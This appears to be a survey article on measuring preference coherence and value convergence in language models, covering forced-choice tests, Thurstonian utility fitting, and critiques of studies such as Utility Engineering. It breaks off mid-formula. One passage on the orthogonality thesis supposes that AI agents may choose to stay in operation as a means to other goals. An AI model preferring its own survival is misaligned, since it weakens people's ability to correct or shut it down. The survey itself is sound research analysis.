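# Value coherence and value convergence in language models as capability grows

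## What it means for a language model to have coherent or shared values

Large language models are the computer programs that generate text for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these assistants for advice and judgements as well as facts, so researchers have begun to study which outcomes the models favour when they have to choose. Preference coherence is the degree to which a model's choices are consistent with a single ranking of outcomes. Value convergence is growing similarity between the preferences of different models as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claimed to have found both, and several later papers test that claim.

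Words like "prefer" and "value" are shorthand here for patterns in choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a model as behaving as if it followed an ordering, and makes no claim about the mechanism inside. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) describes dispositions to choose, which leaves open whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure.

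### How a language model is made

In pretraining, developers take a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and tune them on an enormous body of writing until the program predicts text well. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) mentions all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers and on feedback, often from people who compare two replies and mark the better one.

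Pretraining and later training on human feedback could each shape what a model chooses. Chawla and colleagues point out that the pretraining text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that the people who give feedback may judge the same comparison by different standards. Most experiments on model values use finished assistants, in which the effects of the two stages are mixed. To find out where a preference came from, researchers have to compare an assistant with its base model or train models themselves.

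### Forced choice and position bias

The basic instrument is the forced choice, a question that requires the model to pick one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, labelled A and B, ask which one the model would prefer, and allow only the letter as a reply. One state might be that the model receives a pet parrot, another that AIs gain the legal right to own property. A model can answer the same question differently each time because the software that runs it normally picks words partly at random, so Mazeika and colleagues put most prompts to the model ten times and record how often each option wins. *Social Priors* (2026), a paper on how descriptions of AI users affect models, gets the same information without repetition by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A and B before it writes either.

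A known weakness of this format is position bias, the tendency to pick the option shown first (or second) regardless of its content. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) test for it with exam questions, putting the correct answer in slot A for every question, then in slot B, and so on. An unbiased model would score about the same each time, so they measure the bias as the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy.

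Preference questions have no correct answer whose position can be varied, so researchers show each pair of options in both orders and average the results. If a model always picks the first option, it will choose a parrot ten times out of ten when the parrot is listed first and never when it is listed second. The average is 50 per cent, which is a tie. Testing only one order would have shown a unanimous preference for or against the parrot.

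Such a tie is harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a choice between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. They conclude that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to give a letter. That is a fair reading of this example, since the bias disappears when the sum changes. But averaging over the two orders would also produce a tie for a model too weak to use the descriptions at all, so a tie alone does not establish indifference. Wang and colleagues instead randomise the order on each trial, and their statistical model estimates the effect of position separately from the appeal of each option.

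### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a model says it would choose when nothing follows from the answer. A revealed preference is what a model chooses when it must then carry out the choice. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to do that task. They compare this to designs in behavioural economics that give participants a reason to choose truthfully, usually by paying out on the choice. They recognise that the comparison is only partial, because the only thing at stake for the model is which task it does, and it is an open question whether that matters to a model in the way money matters to a person.

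Describing a hypothetical choice vividly does not make a model's answer a revealed preference. One study told models they controlled a runaway trolley and treated their answers as revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues later objected that the case was hypothetical and the models had little reason to think otherwise. The field uses these terms loosely, and Mazeika and colleagues, for example, classify their method as mainly eliciting stated preferences but in places call the same answers "revealed preferences". Researchers can make a model sort a list it has chosen to sort, but they cannot make global poverty fall whenever a model picks that option, so studies of large moral stakes will mostly have to rely on stated preferences.

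### Completeness, transitivity and cycles

A set of choices gives a ranking of outcomes only if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

Suppose a town can afford only one of a library, a park and a clinic, and a model picks the library over the park and the park over the clinic. If it also picks the library over the clinic, its choices are transitive, and its ranking is library, park, clinic. If it picks the clinic over the library, its choices form a preference cycle, and no ranking fits all three. Three pairs with two possible answers each make eight patterns, of which six match the six possible rankings and two are cycles. Choosing by coin flip would therefore produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average,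 which is a useful baseline for the cycle rates that studies report.

A chooser with cyclic preferences can lose money. If it will pay a dollar for each swap to something it prefers, it can trade the park for the library, the library for the clinic and the clinic for the park, and end up with what it started with, three dollars poorer. Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a Dutch book, and Wang and colleagues mention it among the security risks of unstable preferences.

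They can also arise from a mixture of perfectly orderly rankings. Chawla and colleagues take this idea from the theory of voting, where it goes back to the Middle Ages. Imagine that each answer from the model follows one of three rankings, each equally likely:

- library, park, clinic
- park, clinic, library
- clinic, library, park

The library beats the park in two of the three rankings, the park beats the clinic in two, and the clinic beats the library in two. The majority preferences form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one. A cycle in a model's average choices could therefore come from a model that has no ordering or from one that has several.

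Because the data are frequencies, Chawla and colleagues also use a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If the library is chosen over the park in 70 per cent of trials, and the park over the clinic in 80 per cent, the library should be chosen over the clinic in at least 80 per cent. Choices can break this rule without forming a cycle.

### What a utility function is

When choices over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, a utility function U can represent them by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers, so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. For the town, 3, 2 and 1 would work, and so would 100, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. To give the gaps between the numbers a meaning, researchers need more information, such as how often the chooser picks one outcome over another in many trials. Real choices contain some contradictions,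 so researchers measure how well the best-fitting set of numbers predicts the choices.

Economists often require coherent preferences to meet more conditions than a ranking needs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests six conditions, including completeness, transitivity, and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the presence of a third option not change the choice between the other two. Whether a model counts as coherent depends partly on which of these conditions researchers test.

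A system can have a utility function without having feelings or plans. A program that always picks the alphabetically earlier of two words has complete and transitive preferences, and a utility function predicts its choices without error, but the program has no desires or goals. Showing that a language model has aims of its own therefore requires another kind of evidence.

### Consistent, alike and good

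A model's preferences can be consistent, similar to other models' preferences, or good. Any one of these can hold without the other two, but people often conflate them when discussing model values.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Its preferences could be consistent, because it could rank every state of the world by the number of grains counted, without any cycles. A second machine that cares only about the decimal places of pi would not share that ranking, and neither machine would give human welfare any weight.

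Two models can share values that are neither consistent nor good. Suppose a model prefers cheating a customer by method A to method B, B to C, and C to A, and prefers all three to dealing honestly. A copy of that model would have the same preferences and agree with it on every question.

A model's preferences can also be good without being coherent or shared. A model might choose famine relief over malaria nets, malaria nets over schooling, and schooling over famine relief, while rejecting every harmful option. Most people would call its choices decent, but they form a cycle, and other models may choose quite differently.

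Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A low rate of preference cycles doesn't show what a model ranks highest, and two models may agree only because they share a mistake.

### How the studies measure capability

Researchers usually describe both coherence and convergence as increasing with model capability, so a study's result depends on how it measures capability.

The simplest measure is the parameter count. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, came in sizes from 2.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. Some model names include the count, as in Llama-3.1-70B, but others, such as GPT-4o, don't, which makes it hard to compare models from different developers by size. Size is also only a rough guide to ability. Hendrycks and colleagues found that UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model with extra training on question answering, outscored the largest GPT-3 on the exam they had written.

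That exam, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), became the standard benchmark, and Mazeika and colleagues use it for most of their trends. It has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent on average. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 per cent in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8 per cent, partly by educated guess.

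Leading models have since reached that level. Several now exceed 90 per cent, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which also notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the ceiling and no longer reliably distinguish them. Two models at 91 and 92 per cent may differ greatly in ability, yet they have almost the same position on a graph's MMLU axis. MMLU also fails to separate models at the bottom of the scale, where the three smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored around 25 per cent, although one was nearly five times the size of another. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) finds that the questions do not measure one interchangeable ability, so even between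 these extremes a single score combines different abilities.

Another problem with using MMLU in this field is that both the exam and forced-choice preference tests require the model to answer with a letter. A model that leans towards "A" will lose marks on the exam and also look indifferent in a preference test, so part of any correlation between the two may come from how models handle lettered options and have little to do with values.

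Newer studies can use composite indices, which combine many tests. The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is from models that have taken several of them. The scale has no maximum and its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Wang and colleagues use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which their twenty models score from 12 to 57, because MMLU is saturated for many of those models. Composites have some of the same faults as the benchmarks they combine. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overstates what models can do when their developers optimise for particular benchmarks.

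### The orthogonality thesis

These measurements have drawn attention beyond machine learning because they seem to bear on an older philosophical claim, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a very intelligent system whatever goal one likes would be easy in practice.

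No survey of existing models could refute the orthogonality thesis, even if it found that capable models from rival developers come to prefer the same things, because the thesis allows for any number of actual systems that happen to agree. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay critical of how people use the idea, argues that we can infer almost nothing about which combinations of intelligence and motivation are likely from an argument about which are possible. Likelihood is an empirical matter, and the studies can help to show whether the systems that people build move towards particular values as they improve, and whether the cause is overlapping data and training methods (the shared-training explanation) or capability itself (the attractor explanation).

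A forced choice shows which outcome a model picks, but not whether the model favours it as an end or as a means. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would often share intermediate ones, such as their own survival, because survival helps with almost any goal. So two models that both choose to stay in operation may have no final goal in common.

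## Fitting a utility function to models' choices

Much of the later work on preference coherence reuses or disputes the method of *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2025 and presented at NeurIPS later that year. They had language models choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and tested how well it predicted choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were better for more capable models. The paper also uses these fitted utilities to support its claims that models come to resemble one another and that some of their values are troubling.

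### The outcomes and the models

Each of the 500 outcomes is a short sentence describing an observation about the world. Some are gifts or jobs for the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are tasks, such as spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics. The rest are public events, from a 10 per cent fall in global poverty to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Several, such as the kayak, make little sense for a computer program, but the model still has to choose.

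The forced-choice prompt presents the options as observations about the state of the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Mazeika and colleagues collect ten answers with the options in each order. If a model picks the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, they record an 80 per cent preference for it.

The paper describes its sample as 18 open-source models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, although its appendix lists 28 open-source models. The proprietary models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The open-source ones range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Llama model with 405 billion. All the models in the sample came out before 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. The sample includes only finished assistants, with no base models for comparison.

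### The Thurstonian model

Mazeika and colleagues turn the frequencies into utilities with a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of utility instead of a single number. The curve for an outcome o has a mean μ(o), its typical utility, and a variance σ²(o), which measures how much the utility varies from one answer to the next. In this model, each time the chooser faces two outcomes, it draws a utility at random from each curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw.

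The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the library from the earlier example has a mean utility of 1.0 and the park 0.3, each with a variance of 0.25. The means differ by 0.7, and the variances add up to 0.5, whose square root is about 0.71. Dividing the difference by this square root gives 0.99, and Φ(0.99) is about 0.84, so the chooser should pick the library about 84 per cent of the time. If the park's mean rises to 0.9, this probability drops to 56 per cent. If instead the means stay at 1.0 and 0.3 but each variance rises to 1, the probability drops to 69 per cent because the draws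 are noisier.

To fit the model, a program starts with guesses for all the means and variances, computes the probability for every pair in the data, and adjusts the guesses until the predictions match the observed frequencies as closely as possible. Only differences between means affect the predictions, so adding ten to every mean would change nothing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how models' preferences vary with the setting they are used in, sets a zero point by including "no change" as an outcome and fixing its utility at zero. *Utility Engineering* sets no such zero point for its 500 outcomes, so a positive utility there doesn't mean that a model prefers the outcome to no change.

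A Thurstonian model can't represent a preference cycle. It predicts that the chooser will usually pick whichever option has the higher mean, and if x has a higher mean than y, and y a higher mean than z, then z can't have a higher mean than x. Any cycles in the real choices therefore cause wrong predictions, so researchers can use the quality of the fit as a measure of coherence.

The model leaves more room for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter condition that Chawla and colleagues use. Suppose the library has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, while the park and the clinic have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.25. The formula gives a 63 per cent chance of choosing the library over the park, 92 per cent of choosing the park over the clinic, and only 74 per cent of choosing the library over the clinic. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 92 per cent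 in the last comparison. A model with unequal variances can therefore fit well even when the choices fail the stricter test. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) borrows the method but gives every item the same variance, which rules this pattern out.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking a model about all of them would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues ask about 8,965 pairs (7 per cent) and use the answers to estimate a mean and a variance for each outcome, or 1,000 numbers in total.

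Mazeika and colleagues begin with random pairs, arranged so that every outcome appears in two comparisons, and fit initial utilities to the model's choices. They then look for pairs whose estimated mean utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are more informative because the model's choice is harder to predict. They ask the model about a batch of these pairs, refit the utilities, and repeat. They report that this procedure gives more accurate utilities than random selection for the same number of questions.

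The accuracy test uses other pairs, drawn at random and kept out of the fitting. Holding pairs out guards against overfitting, but drawing them at random makes the test easier than the fitting, because random pairs from such a varied list include many obvious choices, such as one between a new kayak and a devastating asteroid. An accuracy figure from this list is therefore weak evidence of how well the utilities would predict choices between outcomes of similar appeal.

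### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

Mazeika and colleagues measure how decisive each model is, as a sign of completeness. They count a 90–10 split in the answers as 90 per cent confidence, whichever option wins, and average this over all pairs. GPT-4o scores 90.3 per cent. For comparison, they simulate a chooser that answers "A" or "B" by coin flip, which scores 58.7 per cent. Its score is above 50 because twenty flips seldom split evenly. The binomial formula gives an average of 58.8 per cent for the larger share, which matches their simulation.

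Decisiveness is an imperfect measure of completeness, because complete preferences can include indifference between two outcomes. A model could also be decisive on every pair and still have no consistent ordering, so Mazeika and colleagues draw random triples of outcomes and measure how often the model's majority choices form a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues write that the cycle rate drops below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. Their figures for GPT-4o don't quite support that. They report the base-10 logarithm of its cycle rate as −1.61, which is 2.5 per cent. The logarithm for their random chooser is −0.484, or 33 per cent, rather than the theoretical 25. They explain neither discrepancy. Ties may contribute to the higher baseline, because twenty coin flips split evenly in about 18 per cent of pairs and the researchers don't specify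 how they count these. On any of these figures, GPT-4o's choices form cycles at no more than a tenth of the random rate.

In the main result, GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predict 92.0 per cent of the held-out pairs, against 50.3 per cent for the random chooser. Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. The score ignores margins, so a pair that the model splits 11–9 counts as much as one that it decides 20–0. Some of the 8 per cent of misses may therefore be close calls, which would be weaker evidence against a single ranking than firm choices in the wrong direction.

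### Gambles

A ranking depends only on the order of the utilities, but expected utility theory also gives meaning to the gaps between them. It holds that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues test this by adding gambles to the list, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing, and fitting utilities to them as they do for other outcomes.

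Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of 0.6 for receiving $100 and −0.4 for receiving nothing. A gamble with an even chance of each then has an expected utility of 0.1. If the model's choices about the gamble itself imply a utility of 0.3, the error is 0.2. The average error over many gambles falls as models become more capable, but it stays well above zero for every model in the paper's graph.

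This result is useful evidence because the fitting doesn't force it. The gaps between Thurstonian utilities come from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, and mathematically they don't have to predict how it values gambles. Gambles with even odds are a weak test, though, because a model could pass by valuing every gamble halfway between its outcomes, without using the probabilities.

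Mazeika and colleagues also test uncertain events without giving probabilities in the prompt. One such event is a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. They compare its utility with the average utility of wins by individual candidates, weighted by each candidate's chances. The error is again smaller in more capable models. They conclude that the larger models use knowledge of the world and don't just do arithmetic on stated odds.

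### Means to an end

Mazeika and colleagues also test whether models value some situations because of what they lead to. They write 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70 per cent chance of promotion and a 30 per cent chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20 and 80 per cent.

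If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues choose the values of the final states that best reproduce the model's utilities for all four states, and use the remaining error to measure how far the model departs from means-to-an-end reasoning. The error is smaller in more capable models. When they substitute unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work makes promotion less likely, the error is much larger and no longer falls with capability.

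They read this as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to others. It shows that the utilities fit the way such situations usually turn out. But a model could have learned separately from its training text that people approve of hard work and of promotions. Its utilities would then fit the realistic version just as well, without one value depending on the other.

### Questions with open answers

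Every test so far requires the model to answer A or B, so Mazeika and colleagues also ask questions it can answer in its own words, such as which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They then check whether its answer is the option with the highest utility, as estimated from its forced choices.

The two match in more than 60 per cent of the questions for the largest models, and in 36.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. With many paintings to choose from, 60 per cent is far more than chance would produce, so the utilities carry over to a different kind of question. The largest models still name something other than their top-ranked option in a large minority of cases. The answers are also stated preferences, since no real painting is at stake. Wang and colleagues later made models carry out the task they chose.

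### Money now or later

Mazeika and colleagues also ask models to choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. The sum at which a model switches to the later payment shows how much it discounts the future. They compare two standard discount curves. Under exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces a payment's value by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

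GPT-4o's choices follow the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly. After excluding models whose answers produce no consistent curve, Mazeika and colleagues find that the hyperbolic curve fits better as capability rises. They note that people also tend to discount hyperbolically.

This result is in tension with the claim of growing coherence, because hyperbolic discounting leads a chooser to reverse its preferences as time passes. Suppose a delay of n months divides the value of a sum by 1 + 0.1n. Given $1,000 now or $1,090 in a month, the chooser takes the $1,000, because the later sum is worth only $991 to it. If both payments are moved a year later, they are worth about $455 and $474, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. Once the year has passed, it will switch to the $1,000. Exponential discounters never reverse in this way. In the experiment, the earlier payment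 is always immediate, so the results don't show whether the models would reverse their choices.

### Looking inside the models

A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Mazeika and colleagues check whether the fitted utilities can be predicted from these activations. They show a model one outcome at a time and train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility. They then test how well the probe's predictions account for the model's choices between pairs of outcomes.

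The probe does little better than chance on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, but on Llama 3.3 70B, the largest, it comes close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Probes also work better in later layers than in early ones. So in the larger models, information that predicts the ranking is already present when the model processes a single outcome, which makes it harder to dismiss the ranking as a by-product of the two-option format.

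However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To show that these activations guide the choices, researchers would have to alter them and see whether the choices change as expected. Mazeika and colleagues report no such experiment. The activations might also encode something broader, such as how favourably people write about an outcome. And in larger models, the probe has more activations to use as inputs.

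### How strongly coherence tracks capability

Mazeika and colleagues correlate each measure with scores on the MMLU exam across models. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.87 |
| Cycle rate (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Accuracy of the utilities on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
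| Error on gambles with stated odds | −0.87 |
| Error on events without stated odds | −0.68 |
| Error in valuing means, realistic odds | −0.56 |
| Error in valuing means, unrealistic odds | 0.13 |
| Open answers that match the top utility | 0.87 |
| Error of the hyperbolic discount curve | −0.58 |
| Error of the exponential discount curve | 0.09 |

The pattern is strong and appears in several kinds of test, but the tests are not independent. A model that answers erratically will have low confidence, more cycles and badly estimated utilities, and those utilities will match its open answers less often. A single change, from erratic to steady answers, could therefore explain much of the table.

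Capability is also hard to identify as the cause. Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models make up 23 of the 33 entries in the appendix, so the sample has fewer independent cases than data points. Stronger models in the sample also tend to be larger and newer, and their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to follow instructions. Any of these differences could make their answers to questions with lettered options more consistent.

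### What averaging does to an undecided model

Position bias mainly affects a model's weakest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues find that, on pairs where confidence is below 70 per cent, GPT-4o leans towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leans strongly towards "B". Larger models show the effect on fewer pairs.

If a language model answers "A" whichever outcome is listed first, averaging over the two orders produces a tie. The Thurstonian model then assigns the two outcomes about the same mean utility, as far as their comparisons with other outcomes allow.

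Averaging over both orders of the options also affects what "confidence" measures. A model that always answers "A" is perfectly predictable, but it scores 50 per cent, the lowest possible confidence. The rise in average confidence with capability therefore reflects both a decline in position bias and any growth in the strength of preferences, and the averaged score can't separate the two.

Mazeika and colleagues find that the utilities predict held-out choices much better when they average over both orders of the options, and they take this as strong evidence that a model expresses indifference by choosing the same letter in both orders. But averaging would improve the predictions if position affected the answers for any reason, because it removes an influence that no utility function over outcomes could predict. Their example of the car and the money is more persuasive.

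### Robustness checks

To test whether the utilities depend on superficial features of the prompt, Mazeika and colleagues vary it in several ways and compare the resulting utilities:

- They translate the questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They change the capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and add typing errors.
- They reword the question, for example by asking which choice the model would select.
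- They replace the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2.
- They place the question after long records of unrelated software repairs.

They report high correlations between the versions in every case, far above those for randomly generated utilities. The mean utilities also barely change with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, with correlations above 0.99. The number of answers per prompt matters somewhat more, at least for GPT-4o.

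These checks make it unlikely that the rankings are an accident of one wording. But they cover only two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the variations don't change the meaning of the question. Changing the role the model plays has a much larger effect. When Mazeika and colleagues tell a model that it is a particular politician, the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlate at 0.98, but those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlate at only 0.13.

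A fitted utility function therefore describes a model together with its instructions. The assistant's default character may matter most, since it is the one people usually interact with, but the same parameters can produce quite different rankings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* finds that the setting in which people use a model changes its preferences among countries, then tests whether fitted utilities change too.

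### What a good fit can establish

A single ranking describes GPT-4o's choices on these questions well and is stable enough to predict answers outside the data used for fitting, so the choices are not mostly random. The coin-flipping chooser shows that the method doesn't find order in random choices.

Mazeika and colleagues contrast the existing view that biased training data shape what models write with their own view that utility maximisation does. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a newsletter issue for general readers from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the team work, describes models as "optimizing for internally learned values". The two views are compatible, so the utility function's fit to models' choices doesn't decide between them. Most writing treats falling poverty as good and asteroid impacts as bad, and a model that had absorbed those attitudes would rank the outcomes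 consistently. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that overlapping pretraining data help to explain why models' values become similar. They argue that utilities have more structure than simple biases. The results on gambles give this argument some support, but a structured ranking can still come from the training text.

They also acknowledge that the outcomes have no common starting point. A model that assumes doctors can already cure cancer may assign little utility to the news that they can, while a model without that assumption may assign it a high utility, even if both care equally about cancer patients. This matters most when comparing models. Moral rules are also hard to express as utilities. If a model would never kill an innocent person whatever the benefit, the utility function would need an infinite value to represent that rule.

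### Later uses of the method

Researchers have since applied the same approach to other models and narrower lists. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asks about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each, so it doesn't need to select pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities separately within each subject, such as numbers of people saved in different countries. Saving more members of a group almost always gets a higher utility than saving fewer, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998, though the paper is mainly about a gap between such utilities and behaviour.

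That check varies a number, which makes the better option easy to recognise. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) instead varies the content of statements so that each is slightly better or worse than the next, and finds that current models are less coherent than earlier work suggested.

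## Strengthening one option step by step to test consistency

Researchers can fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices and still not know how the model would choose if one option changed slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar test this by making outcomes from *Utility Engineering* better or worse step by step. They reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B, except in unusual cases. Suppose a model picks a park over a library, and a park with a playground over a plain park. If it then picks the library over the park with a playground, its three choices form a preference cycle.

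### Building the ladders

Ajayi and colleagues started from 510 outcomes and kept those with a quality that can vary by degree. They dropped sums of money, which differ only in amount, and yes-or-no events such as the abolition of the US Electoral College. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a seven-step ladder for each of 146 outcomes. The original outcome is step 4, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. If the outcome is bad, such as a recession, step 1 is the most severe version and step 7 is the mildest.

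Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited all 146. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 chose the better step in at least 95 per cent of 42 paired comparisons, judged that each step changed only the intended quality, and put the seven steps back in order after shuffling. Ajayi and colleagues kept the 100 ladders that passed.

The model then makes a forced choice between each step and each of the same 30 comparison statements, which also come from *Utility Engineering*. This gives 210 pairs per ladder, and the model answers each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. The total is 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model.

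A ladder has one curve for each comparison statement, consisting of the seven win rates. A coherent model should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one, so the curve should never fall. Ajayi and colleagues give these two examples:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
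| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because the model chooses step 5 slightly less often than step 4. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall.

### Results with and without reasoning

Many recent models can reason before they answer by writing out intermediate steps. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning off and on, and several others in only one mode. The table shows the strict score and, for comparison, the percentage of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

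| Model | Strict score, off | Strict score, on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – | 81.5 | – |
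| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – | 83.6 | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 | – | 84.0 |

The average strict score is 59.5 per cent, including a base model that scores much lower. Yet when the models compare two steps of the same ladder directly, they pick the better one an average of 97.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning does so 99.4 per cent of the time, but 41 per cent of its curves contain a reversal. Its choices between the steps and the comparison statements therefore sometimes contradict its direct judgements about which step is better.

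These scores conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence rises with capability. GPT-5.4 Standard, the largest of its family, scores lower than Mini both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning scores higher than Standard without it. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, two much weaker models, score about as high without reasoning as GPT-5.4 Standard does with it. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes the small model more coherent, but they don't test this.

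The evidence against a steady rise in coherence with capability comes mostly from one model family with three sizes. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the sample, has the highest score. The results show that a larger model can be less coherent than a smaller one in the same family, but they can't rule out a looser relation between coherence and capability across developers.

Reasoning adds 17 to 33 points for the GPT-5.4 models, and the smallest gains the most. Opus gains only about 4 points and Nemotron 2, while GLM loses nearly 9, so the large gains may be specific to the GPT-5.4 family. The prompts also differ, since only the reasoning prompt tells the model to take its time.

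### Small dips and flat curves

Under the strict score, a tiny dip fails a curve just as a complete reversal does. A curve passes only if none of its six moves from one step to the next is a dip. If dips occurred independently at 8 per cent of moves, only about 61 per cent of curves would pass, which is close to the average in the experiment. A model can therefore follow a ranking most of the time and still have a poor strict score.

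Ajayi and colleagues anticipate this objection and report two less strict measures. The first, isotonic regression, fits the never-falling curve closest to the observed one and scores how much of the variation it explains, from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.932. Their version also allows curves that never rise, so this score alone doesn't show that the trend is upward. The second, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks the direction and supplies the trend columns in the table. On average, it finds a significant upward trend in 77.2 per cent of curves.

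They also test whether the step number helps to predict choices left out of the fitting. For each ladder, they fit this formula to 80 per cent of the pairs:

P(ladder statement wins) = σ( α + β(t − 4) + γ_c )

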